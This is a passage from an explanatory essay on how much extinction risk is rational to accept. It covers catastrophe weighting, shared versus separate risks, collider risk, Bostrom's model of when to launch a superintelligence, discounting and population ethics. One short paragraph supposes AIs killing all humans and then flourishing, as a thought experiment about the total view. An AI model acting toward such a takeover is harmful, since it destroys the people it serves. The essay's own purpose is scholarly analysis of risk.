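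The evidence for refusal at any odds is weak, because the question was hypothetical and the emailed wording mentioned only one probability. A related experiment suggests, though, that misunderstanding a tiny probability does not fully explain the refusals. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009), in *The influence of fear in decisions*, asked 50 students to choose between gambles on how long kidnappers would hold them. All of them chose consistently while the periods were bearable, but when one possibility was 40 years, 52% did not choose as their earlier answers predicted.

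To allow for absolute refusal, Chichilnisky adds a term for the catastrophe that does not depend on its probability. In a simple version, the value of an option is

λ × (expected utility) + (1 − λ) × (utility of the worst outcome)

If a person values their life at $3 million and the reward is $220,000, they will refuse the pill however small the risk of death if the worst outcome gets more than about 7% of the weight. This result holds only if refusing carries no risk of death. Someone with a 0.2% chance of dying this year runs a one-in-a-billion risk of death about every 16 seconds. If death is possible under both options, the extra term for the worst outcome is the same for both and cancels out, leaving ordinary expected utility.

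A rule against accepting any risk of extinction has the same difficulty, since it would forbid every option. A narrower rule could forbid only actions that might themselves cause extinction, but it would stop humanity from deflecting an asteroid that had a one in a million chance of killing everyone if the attempt had a one in a billion chance of doing so. Always choosing the lowest total risk would permit the deflection but, like infinite disvalue, would rule out any gain that made extinction even slightly more likely. Ignoring risks below some threshold, such as one in a billion, would permit some of those gains, but a thousand projects just under the threshold would together carry a risk of almost one in a million.

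### Curved utility or extra weight

Giving extra weight to bad outcomes is not the best way to justify caution about extinction. For small gains, the risk function r(p) = p² only halves the acceptable risk, whereas raising the curvature of utility from 1 to 2 in Jones's growth model cut the total risk from 33% to 4%. Buchak's theory also permits risk aversion without requiring it, so it gives a risk-neutral gambler no reason to stop.

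Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin which suggests that curvature cannot fully explain how cautious people are. If curvature were someone's only reason for always turning down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, they would also have to turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount. This is a serious problem for explaining caution about small bets, but it matters less for gambles with the world, where the prize may be large enough for diminishing returns to be important.

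A curved utility function can also favour extinction if it applies to the value of whole futures. If utopia has a utility of 50, dystopia −150 and extinction 0, a 70% chance of utopia and a 30% chance of dystopia give an expected utility of −10, which is worse than extinction. But anyone who assigns these utilities is explicitly claiming that dystopia is three times as bad as utopia is good, and others can dispute that claim. Under Buchak's rule, an agent can prefer extinction even while believing that utopia is as good as dystopia is bad.

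Extra weight makes the most difference for people who see no diminishing returns, such as someone who thinks two Earths are exactly twice as good as one. With r(p) = p², this person would refuse Cowen's double-or-nothing bet at 51% but accept it if the chance of winning were above 71%.

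## Adding up risk and benefit across persons

Goetz expected some readers to object that a good person would not gamble with everyone's life. He replied that altruism towards the living makes no difference. An altruist adds up everybody's utility, so if a new technology gives everyone a 1% gain, the total gain rises with the number of people just as fast as the total loss does.

This is correct if everyone shares the gain. Suppose that each of N people has a utility of 100 now and would have 101 if the gamble succeeded. The altruist gambles if

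(1 − p) × N × 101 > N × 100

and N cancels, as it does in Jones's rule, which leaves the same cutoff of 0.99% that a selfish person would use.

### When only a few people gain

If only m of the N people gain, the population no longer cancels. The altruist's cutoff becomes

p < m / (100N + m)

Suppose a technology gives a 1% gain to one million people and nothing to the rest of the world's 8 billion. The altruist would accept an extinction risk of at most one in 800,000. The people who gain, if they cared only about themselves, would accept a risk nearly 8,000 times as high. Under Jones's rule, the highest acceptable hazard rate likewise falls from about 1.7% a year to about 0.017% if only one person in a hundred gets the 10% growth.

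This correction makes little difference to some of Goetz's examples. If a quarter of humanity benefits from faster computers, the cutoff falls to about a quarter of what it was, which would hardly affect his conclusion. The correction matters more for a weapon that helps one side in a war. The United States and its allies stood to gain most from the atomic bomb, but igniting the atmosphere would have killed people in neutral countries too.

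*Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* considers projects such as power plants, where a small group often bears the risk and other people get the benefits. An extinction risk instead falls on everyone, and the group that benefits from taking it may be small.

### Separate risks and a shared risk

Adding up risk and benefit also raises a problem unrelated to who gains. Suppose a government has to choose between two policies for the world's 8 billion people. Under one, each person runs a separate 1-in-1,000 risk of death. Under the other, everyone shares a single 1-in-1,000 risk, so either all of them die or none do.

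| | Separate risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths | 8 million | 8 million |
| Most likely result | About 8 million deaths | No deaths |
| Chance that everyone dies | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

With separate risks, the number of deaths would almost certainly be within 10,000 of 8 million. That is a terrible loss, but births could replace it, and humanity could survive the same loss every year for a thousand years. If humanity took the shared risk every year instead, it would have a 63% chance of dying out in that time.

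In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that bears on this choice. He assumed that each person's preferences obey the vNM axioms, that society's preferences obey them too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. People who care only about their own survival have no reason to prefer either policy, because their chance of dying is the same under both. If everyone is like this, society must be indifferent too.

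Most people do care about others, but this does not always lead them to prefer separate risks. If a parent with three children faces separate risks, there is about a 0.3% chance that the parent will outlive at least one child. The shared risk eliminates that possibility, but it carries a 0.1% chance that the whole family will die, compared with one in a trillion with separate risks. A parent who dreads burying a child might choose the shared risk, while one who wants some of the family to carry on would choose separate risks. Harsanyi's sum would include both preferences, so his theorem does not imply that a society of such parents must be indifferent between the two kinds of risk.

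### Aversion to catastrophe and concern for equality

Many people think one disaster with a thousand victims is worse than a thousand accidents with one victim each. Kent adopts a mild version of this view as a principle of risk analysis, that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one. How much this principle matters depends on how quickly the harm to society rises with the number of deaths.

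| Cost of D deaths | The shared risk, compared with separate risks |
|---|---|
| D^0.9 | Half as bad |
| D | Equally bad |
| D^1.1 | Twice as bad |
| D² | 1,000 times as bad |

Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a concern for fairness can lead to a cost like D^0.9, which makes the shared risk the better policy. If we must either expose one of two people to certain death or give each a separate 50% chance of dying, expected deaths are one either way, and the equal split seems fairer. The equal split gives a 25% chance of no deaths, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. Someone who prefers it, and whose utility depends only on the number of deaths, must therefore prefer an even chance of zero or two deaths to one certain death. Keeney proved that any utility function over deaths that favours equal risks must be risk-seeking in this way, and that this conflicts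 with aversion to catastrophe.

*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* reports an attempt to find out which attitude people have. People chose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of N and an independent 1/N risk of death for each person. Most people's answers fitted aversion to catastrophe better than a preference for equal risks. But in a large population, the independent risks have only about a one-in-ten-million chance of killing ten or more people, so the answers are weak evidence of attitudes to extinction.

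Keeney's result also depends on the assumption that only the number of deaths matters. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* drops this assumption and counts the fairness of the process and the equality of the final outcome separately from the number of deaths. Fairness of the process gives no reason to prefer either of the two policies, because everyone runs the same risk under both.

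Equality of final outcomes does favour the shared risk. With separate risks, 8 million people die and the rest survive, but with the shared risk nobody is worse off than anyone else. The economist Marc Fleurbaey has proposed evaluating each outcome by the equal level of wellbeing that would be as good as the actual distribution, and then taking the expected value. Suppose survivors have a utility of 1 and the dead 0, and a planner finds the equal level by averaging the square roots of people's utilities and squaring the result. The outcome of the separate risks is then worth 0.999², or about 0.998, and the shared risk is worth 0.999. This planner would accept a shared risk of almost 2 in 1,000, with almost 16 million expected deaths, to avoid the separate risks.

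A planner who cares more about equality will accept a higher risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner describe a "Rawlsian" planner, who considers only the person who is worst off. If each person faces a separate risk, somebody is practically certain to die, so this planner would prefer even a 99% chance of extinction to separate risks.

Few people who value equality would go that far, and they don't have to, because the calculation leaves out whatever is lost only if everyone dies. Kent lists the record of how life on Earth evolved, almost all record of human culture, and the generations who would have come later. Anyone who values these things has a reason to avoid the shared risk, whether or not 8 billion deaths are more than a thousand times as bad as 8 million. A person would prefer the shared risk only if they thought equality among the living mattered more than all these losses combined.

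### Whether expected utility rules out equality

Goetz once argued that rational people cannot value equality. In *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, he points out that an expected-utility maximiser considers an even chance of 10 or 0 utility as good as a certain 5, and so does not mind if one possible future self gets everything and another gets nothing. He thinks the same reasoning should apply to different people, so that one person at 10 and another at 0 are as good as two people at 5. Society should then maximise average utility, however unequally people share it. Goetz found this shocking, and concluded that we must either become average utilitarians or stop defining rationality as maximising expected utility.

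With a fixed population, average and total utility rank every outcome in the same order, so the dispute is about equality. Wei Dai objected that the independence axiom is much less plausible for people than for gambles. Applied to people, it means that if one group is better than another, adding the same extra person to both cannot reverse the ranking. But someone who judges groups by the gap between the best-off and worst-off members would prefer a group with utilities of 10 and 11 to one with 4 and 6, because the gaps are 1 and 2. If a person at 5 joins each group, the gaps become 6 and 2, and the preference reverses. This measure of equality may be crude, but it is not obviously irrational. Another commenter suspected that independence is just as questionable for gambles, which is close to Buchak's view.

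In Goetz's example, Betty and Veronica live in a nursing home and never remember who got the last balloon. Veronica likes balloons slightly more than Betty does. If you have one balloon to give away every day, average utilitarianism requires you to give it to Veronica every time, and Goetz thought an expected-utility maximiser would have to do the same.

This does not follow, because a utility function can apply to the whole outcome, including who gets what. If your utility after 100 days is 11 times the square root of Veronica's balloons plus 10 times the square root of Betty's, you will give Veronica about 55 balloons and Betty about 45. You are maximising your utility and your preferences are consistent, but you are not adding up Betty's and Veronica's utilities. Another reply was that equality seems less important when one person's need is greater. If Veronica had no food and Betty had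 plenty of rather bland food, most people would be happy to give every spare meal to Veronica.

The commenters also referred Goetz to an older debate about Harsanyi's theorem. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin for a prize is fairer than handing it to one person, although Harsanyi's assumptions make the two equally good if it does not matter who wins. Amartya Sen questioned whether the theorem supports utilitarianism in its ordinary sense, since vNM utilities need not measure wellbeing.

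Goetz later asked only that people treat his argument as evidence, and it is weak evidence. An expected-utility maximiser may value equality, be averse to catastrophe, or care about neither, so rationality alone does not settle whether a shared risk is worse than separate ones.

### What evolution favours

Another of Goetz's arguments against relying on altruism was that selfish agents would out-compete unselfish ones. A commenter replied that evolution favours whatever leaves the most surviving offspring, which may not be selfishness. Theorists have also studied how evolution shapes attitudes to separate and shared risks.

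Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, explain why a population grows more slowly when its members share a risk than when they face it separately. In a simple example, members of a species live for one season and leave either one or four offspring, with equal probability. If the risks are separate, members of a large population average 2.5 offspring, so the population grows 2.5-fold each season. If the risk is shared, everyone leaves four offspring in a good season and one in a bad season. One good and one bad season together multiply the population by 4, which is equivalent to doubling each season. After 20 seasons, the population has grown about 90 million-fold with separate risks, but typically only a million-fold with a shared risk.

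If x is the number of offspring and E stands for the expected value, the long-run growth rates are

separate risks: ln E(x)

shared risk: E(ln x)

The shared risk always gives the lower rate, so evolution should favour individuals who are more averse to shared risks. If x can be zero, the logarithm is minus infinity and the population eventually dies out, however well it does in good seasons. Collins's *Impatience and aggregate risk* describes such a population, whose mean size stays constant only because of a small chance that it has doubled in every generation. This is much like Cowen's bet on the Earth.

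This result does not hold in every case. According to Robson and Samuelson, Robatto and Szentes showed that a population that grows continuously does as well under a shared risk to its growth rate as it would growing steadily at the average rate. In the example, the shared gamble between one and four offspring is worse than a certain 2.5 but as good as a certain 2, the number given by averaging the growth rates. Robson and Samuelson find that shared and separate risks differ again if individuals need time to mature, but separate risks are not always better. Occasional shared changes in the death rate raise long-run growth, compared with a constant death rate at the average level.

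Those findings concern fluctuations from which a population can recover. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017) treats natural disasters, which cut the population suddenly, as a different kind of shared risk. A 10% chance each season of a disaster that kills 90% of the population lowers the long-run growth rate by about 0.23. If each individual instead faced a separate 9% risk of death, with the same expected deaths, the growth rate would fall by only 0.09. If the disaster killed everyone, the difference would be infinite.

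Selection can favour caution only if the cautious survive when the bold die, so this does not refute Goetz. Suppose bold individuals leave 1% more offspring than cautious ones, but their behaviour has a 1-in-1,000 chance in each generation of causing a disaster. If the disaster kills only the bold, the cautious will eventually be the only ones left. If it kills everyone, the cautious leave fewer offspring and are no more likely to survive. In that case, the population has a 61% chance of lasting 500 generations, and if it does, the bold would outnumber the cautious by about 145 to 1, starting from equal numbers.

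Goetz is therefore right that natural selection would not protect humanity from this kind of danger, though selfishness as such is not the reason. Selection for caution requires several populations, far enough apart that the careful ones can outlive the reckless ones. Our ancestors may have lived in such populations, small groups that a flood or famine could destroy one at a time. If so, people may have inherited some aversion to shared risks, but there has been no such selection against risks to the whole species.

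People's concern for their descendants also affects how they see the risks of individual death and human extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare a selfish person with the head of a family line. Let m be the yearly chance of an individual's death and M the yearly chance of human extinction. The selfish person discounts the future at a rate of about m + M and does not care which risk kills them. In the family line, births are assumed to replace individual deaths, so its head discounts the future at only M. If m is 1% and M is 0.1%, the selfish person's rate is about 1.1% and the family head's is 0.1%.

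The paradox in the title is that people who come to believe extinction is more likely care less about the future, and so have less reason to protect it. If M rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the family's expected future shrinks from about 1,000 years to 500. Removing a separate one-off 1% risk of extinction today then gains the family five expected years instead of ten. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people expect to lower M itself, since these also make the future longer and more valuable.

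### Kent's test for collider experiments

Kent added up the risk to each person from the Brookhaven collider, which some feared might destroy the Earth. He multiplied the physicists' upper limit on the probability of this, 2 × 10⁻⁸, by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got a maximum of 120 expected deaths. With another group's most cautious limit, 10⁻⁵, the maximum was 60,000.

He then asked whether anyone would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill that many people. He guessed most people would set the acceptable number below about ten, and was confident the collider would not have got permission if it had been certain to kill 120. If so, a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is not enough on its own to justify the experiment. Kent thought the risk would be negligible only if the expected number of deaths were well below one, which requires a probability far below 1.6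 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Alvaro de Rujula, who led the group that calculated the 2 × 10⁻⁸ limit, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent concedes that a risk of this size would not worry an individual, since it is comparable to a typical American's annual chance of dying in a shark attack. But 6 billion separate risks of that size would kill about 120 people, and those deaths would not be negligible.

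Kent treats a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as 120 certain deaths, on the principle that large disasters are at least proportionally bad. Someone with Keeney's preference for equal risks would reject that principle. If the harm of D deaths is measured as D^0.9, the risk at the physicists' limit is as bad as about 17 certain deaths instead of 120. That is still more than Kent thinks most people would accept, so his conclusion depends little on who is right about catastrophe aversion.

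Kent's test shows only that the limit is not reassuring by itself, since the real risk may be zero. He answers the objection that the test ignores the experiment's benefits by pointing out that people who say they would refuse to let the collider kill 120 people already know what it is for. He grants that the research might one day lead to a discovery that saves many lives.

The test is a greater challenge to Goetz, who thought the Large Hadron Collider worth running at a one-in-a-million risk because it would improve people's lives by more than one part in a million. At the 2009 population, that risk amounts to 6,800 expected deaths. For a person with 40 years left to live, a millionth of that time is 21 minutes. Goetz must therefore think it acceptable to run a machine certain to kill 6,800 randomly chosen people if everyone else gets a benefit worth slightly more than 21 minutes of life.

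Most people would probably find this outrageous, but each person's chance of being chosen would be one in a million, the same as under the shared risk, so adding up utilities gives the same answer in both cases. Societies also tolerate more than a million road deaths a year, partly to save many people a little time. Someone who accepts the collider but not the 6,800 deaths has to explain the difference, either by arguing that shared risks are less bad or by denying that tiny benefits to billions of people can add up to the value of a life. Denying that would also undermine Goetz's reply to the altruist, which depends on adding up small gains.

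### A few people deciding for everyone

All these methods assume that whoever makes the decision takes everyone into account. Growiec and Prettner doubt this will happen with advanced AI. They expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the choice, and think these people's public behaviour suggests an unusually low aversion to existential risk. Rivalry between countries or companies might also push them to take a risk they would otherwise refuse.

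In their model, the acceptable risk depends heavily on who makes the decision. A planner with a gamma of 0.7 would accept any risk of immediate extinction short of certainty. The limit falls to 45% with a gamma of 1, 0.28% with a gamma of 1.5, and about one in 87,000 with a gamma of 2. The exact limits depend on the scale of utility, but their order does not. Jones similarly told SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to take such gambles than the average person.

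There may always be some people like this. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, find that a population facing shared risks grows fastest in the long run if its members differ in how cautious they are. In a mix close to the best one, relative risk aversion, which is what gamma measures, is spread evenly between zero and two. If people's attitudes to consumption followed that pattern, half of them would have a gamma below 1, at which Jones's planner may never stop gambling. A mixture does well when bold people risk only themselves and cautious people can carry on if they fail, but the caution of others gives no protection when a few bold people can gamble with everyone's survival.

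## Counting future generations

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. The calculations so far have mostly counted only people alive now. Counting later generations can cut the acceptable risk of extinction from 97% to almost nothing if they don't share the gain, or leave it unchanged if they do.

### Longer lives for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human. He takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. These people have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure ageing, giving everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Their life expectancy would be about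 1,400 years.

If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a radical change in medicine everyone now alive will die too.

The cutoff is lower if the benefit is smaller. If the superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the living should accept a risk of up to 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

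Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year less than the one before. He notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. With a curvature of 0.26, which he takes from health economics, a person would accept at most a 40% risk of death to double their remaining life, but up to 93% for 1,400 years. A ceiling on the value of a life would make more difference, because if no life, however long, could be worth more than twice the 40 years, the acceptable risk could not exceed 50%.

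### How later generations change the cutoff

Suppose that if humanity survives, the lives of later generations will be worth 1,000 times the 40 years that the present generation has left. For each person alive today, refusing to launch is then worth 40 + 40,000 = 40,040 years. If only the living gain, a successful launch is worth 1,400 + 40,000 = 41,400 years, and the cutoff is

1 − 40,040/41,400 = 3.3%

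The gain is the same as before, but there is now much more to lose.

| Value of later generations (present generation's 40 years = 1) | Cutoff if only the living gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 3.3% |
| 1 million | 0.003% |

If the lives of later generations also become worth 35 times as much, the cutoff is 97% in every row. The size of the future population cancels out for the same reason the size of the present population did in Goetz's reply to the altruist.

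People can also give later generations less weight than the living. Someone who thinks the future is worth 1,000 times the present generation's 40 years, but gives later people 1% of the weight of the living, should use the row for 10 and accept a risk of up to 76%.

Estimates of the future's size vary enormously. *The discount rate is not zero* allows for the continuing risk of catastrophe and estimates that humanity will last another 8,200 years, with a trillion people still to be born. Their lives would be worth about 230 times the remaining years of everyone now alive, and the cutoff would be about 13%. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, cite Bostrom's earlier estimate that a civilisation which settled the stars could support at least 10³² lives of a century each. With that many future lives, the cutoff would be about one in 10²¹ if only the living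 gained.

These cutoffs apply only if humanity is otherwise safe. If refusing to launch left a 10% chance of extinction from other causes, which a successful launch would remove, the 3.3% cutoff would rise to 13%.

### Longer lives in Jones's model

Jones finds the same pattern in his model of a technology with a one-time risk of extinction. In the cases below, gamma is 2, and the technology either leaves the yearly death rate at 1% or halves it, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

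| Technology and discounting | Cutoff if mortality stays the same | Cutoff if mortality halves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, ordinary discounting | 4.9% | 29% |
| Infinite consumption, ordinary discounting | 7.1% | 30% |
| Infinite consumption, very low discounting | 3.1% | 91% |

Halving mortality matters more than infinite consumption because utility has a ceiling that limits how good each year can be but not how many years people live. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk, since both affect whether people are alive.

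The size of the effect depends on the rate at which the planner discounts the whole population's future. Jones calculates this rate by adding the death rate to the rate of time preference and subtracting the birth rate. The result is 2% a year in the ordinary case and 1.5% if mortality is halved. A constant yearly benefit is worth a third more at 1.5% than at 2%, and that increase alone would justify a risk of up to 25%. Faster growth raises the limit to 29%.

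With very low discounting, the rate falls from 0.55% to 0.05%, so the future becomes worth 11 times as much. That alone justifies a risk of up to 1 − 1/11, or 91%. If mortality stays the same, however, caring more about the future makes the planner more cautious. As the rate approaches zero, so does the highest acceptable risk, because the planner would be risking an endless future for a limited gain.

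Part of the jump to 91% comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so halving the death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. He adds a simpler example in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans then permanently doubles the population, and a utilitarian who does not discount would still accept a risk as high as 50%.

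### When waiting is possible

All the cutoffs above compare taking the gamble now with never getting the prize. If people can wait for a safer version, they have much less reason to accept a large risk.

This is especially true of gains to later generations. Suppose humanity will last another 10,000 years if it avoids disaster. In Jones's example of doubled lifespans, the planner would accept a 50% risk of extinction if the only alternative were never having the technology. If a safe version will arrive in a century, waiting loses only the first century's gain. Counting each year without the technology as one unit, launching now is worth 20,000 units if it succeeds and waiting is worth 100 + 2 × 9,900 = 19,900, so the highest risk the planner would accept drops to 0.5%.

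Waiting costs the living much more, because many of them will die before the safer version arrives. Bostrom works out how long they should wait. Let p be the current risk that a launch would kill everyone, and suppose that safety research reduces it at a rate r. Another year of waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe by about r × p. It also brings a probability m₀ of dying before the launch, which is a loss only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is about m₀ × (1 − p). People should launch once the cost exceeds the benefit. With a small correction for m₁, the death rate after a successful launch, this happens when

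p < (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

In Bostrom's main case, m₀ is 2.5% a year and m₁ is 0.07%. If research never makes the launch safer, r is zero and the cutoff is 97% again. If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the cutoff is 69%. At 5% a year it is 32%, and at 10% it is 19%.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
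|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 5 years |

The best delay is short when progress is very slow, because waiting barely lowers the risk, and when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, people should wait about nine years and then launch at a risk of 32%. Nearly a fifth of them would die in the meantime, but average life expectancy would be 774 years, compared with 700 if they launched at once.

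The option to wait also limits the effect of a very large prize. In a take-it-or-leave-it choice, an infinitely good life after the launch would justify any risk short of certain death. If people can wait while the risk falls by 5% a year, such a life would raise the cutoff only from 32% to 33%, since waiting improves their chance of getting it.

People of different ages should disagree about when to launch. With a 50% starting risk and 5% progress, someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

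Progress in ordinary medicine would favour waiting longer. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 100, the take-it-or-leave-it cutoff would fall only from 97% to 93%. But with safety improving by 5% a year, the risk at which people should stop waiting would fall from 32% to 15%.

In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest just after a superintelligence becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. In these models, the best course is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. He warns that a pause could also do harm, for example by coming too early, pushing the work into secret projects or never ending.

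Even modest concern for later generations lengthens the wait considerably. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the future. In the same 50% case, they would wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 16% instead of 32%. If later generations counted fully, were worth 1,000 times the present generation's 40 years and gained nothing from the launch, the best delay would be about 130 years. The risk would fall below 0.1%, but nearly everyone now alive would have died by then.

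### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström is shocked that Bostrom, long a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, published an argument for moving quickly. He calls Bostrom's remark that he is only adopting a person-affecting perspective "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusion while other people act on it. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and Bostrom postponed the analysis that includes future generations.

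Bostrom replied to similar criticism in the online discussion. He would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and that working out what each part implies is useful. He also pointed out that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. He said the 97% figure shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. The paper says that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

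Häggström's objection about preferences is harder to answer. Bostrom measures what people stand to gain in quality-adjusted life years. But people alive now may also want their grandchildren to have children, or want humanity to continue. Häggström suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. Someone who considers only existing people, but counts all their preferences, would have to include these concerns.

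Bostrom discusses people's concern for one another. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and young people an earlier one for their parents' sake, so he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. This does not cover concern for people who do not exist yet. He agreed in the discussion that some people have this concern, and thought it belonged in a separate analysis.

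The strength of these preferences is uncertain. One commenter argued that falling birth rates and the slow response to climate change show that most people care mainly about themselves and those close to them. In a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, only 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that life in the future would be much better than today. Many people seem to care about later generations once they think about them, but these answers do not show how much of their own lives they would give up.

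Häggström is also concerned about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes asking for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority could still vote to risk the lives of those who refused, and children and later generations could not vote.

Another critic argued against the 97% figure using Bostrom's own definitions. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. His simple model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to certain death for 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. The first option is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the second leaves 240 million survivors who could rebuild, though most people would find even the second horrible.

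Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. Those are reasons to treat the two deals differently, but they don't affect the point about rebuilding, which holds as long as later generations count for at least a little.

Some commenters objected that death is not the worst possible outcome. If a failed launch left everyone in servitude for 1,400 years, and those years were as bad as the 1,400 years after a successful launch would have been good, the take-it-or-leave-it cutoff would fall from 97% to 49%.

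### Total, average and person-affecting views

Whether to include later generations is a question in population ethics, the branch of ethics that compares outcomes in which different people exist. Its main views can be stated as formulas. For a population of n people with an average wellbeing of a,

total view: value = n × a

average view: value = a

critical-level view: value = n × (a − c)

where c is the level of wellbeing above which adding a person makes the world better. The total view is the special case in which c is zero.

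Tarsney and Thomas give an example where these views disagree. Ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1. We can raise all of them to 2, or leave them as they are and create new people with a wellbeing of 1.5. On the total view, creating people is better if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. On the average view it is never better, because the average would stay below 1.5. On a person-affecting view, helping the existing people is also better, because creating new people has no value.

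All of these views have consequences that many people reject. The total view implies what philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. A critical level above zero avoids this, but implies that adding people whose lives are worth living can make the world worse. On the average view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

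The person-affecting view fits the common belief that having a happy child is a morally neutral choice. But suppose a couple could have no child, or have a child and give that child either a good life or an excellent one. If each life is exactly as good an outcome as having no child, the two outcomes must be equally good, although the excellent life is plainly better for the child. Defenders can reply that creating a person is neither better nor worse than not creating one, but also not exactly as good. They then have to explain how to weigh such neutral changes against other gains and losses.

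The average view seems to make extinction much less important than the total view does, since a larger population is not better in itself. Tarsney and Thomas show that this changes once the average includes everyone who exists whatever we do, such as past people and animals. Adding n people with a wellbeing of w to a background population of Z, with an average of z, changes the average by

n × (w − z) / (Z + n)

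If Z is much larger than n, this is close to n × (w − z) / Z, which grows in proportion to the number of people added. The average view then behaves like a critical-level view, with the background average as the critical level.

In the earlier example, suppose there are also 10 trillion animals with a wellbeing of zero. Raising the ten billion people from 1 to 2 brings the overall average to 0.002. Creating 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 1.5 brings it to about 0.016, so creating them is now better on the average view. If the animals' average wellbeing were 2, the new people would lower the overall average. Someone who holds the average view therefore has a strong reason to prevent extinction only if future lives are likely to be better than those of the background population.

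On the total view, later beings count whether or not they are human. If AIs killed everyone but went on to live good lives, their future could replace some of the value of humanity's, whereas an asteroid would leave no successors. Suppose the AIs' future were worth half as much as humanity's. In the example where later generations are worth 1,000 times the present generation's 40 years and only the living gain, the cutoff would rise from 3.3% to about 6%. Nobody knows whether such AIs would be conscious or live well, and most people would not consider them a substitute for humanity.

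Some reasons to value humanity's survival also do not depend on adding up wellbeing. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, a survey by Mogensen, includes perfectionism, which values achievements such as knowledge and art. A perfectionist who thinks adding happy people is neutral may still think extinction would be a great loss.

### Discounting

Counting later generations makes little difference if their wellbeing is heavily discounted. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today counts as much as 19 deaths a century from now, or almost 7 trillion deaths a thousand years from now.

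The table applies different discount rates to Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching. The last column assumes that the population would otherwise stay constant forever and that only people alive today would live longer.

| Discount rate | Cutoff if only the living count | Cutoff if later generations count too |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 44% | 30% |
| 1% | 69% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 35% |
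| 0.01% | 97% | 11% |
| 0.001% | 97% | 1.3% |

At a 3% discount rate, the two views give fairly similar answers, since neither gives much weight to anything more than a century away. At very low rates their answers differ widely, because one view gives full weight to the living person's extra centuries and the other also does so for everyone who would come later. A government that uses an ordinary discount rate has therefore already made much of the ethical decision, even if it says future people count equally.

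Some reasons for discounting future benefits are not about ethics. Extra income is worth less to people who will be richer, but the curvature of utility already accounts for that. Humanity may also become extinct before a benefit arrives, which justifies a discount equal to the hazard rate. The remaining reason is pure time preference, which gives less weight to a benefit only because it comes later. People often discount their own future this way, and they bear the consequences themselves. Discounting other people's welfare this way is harder to justify, because when a person lives does not seem to affect how much their suffering matters.

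Goetz nevertheless thought rational agents would discount. In a later essay, *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, he argues that under standard assumptions they should not care about the distant future, even if life spreads through space. A civilisation that expands in all directions at a constant speed fills a volume proportional to t³ after t years. If its value is proportional to that volume, its discounted value in year t is proportional to

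t³ × e^(−ρt)

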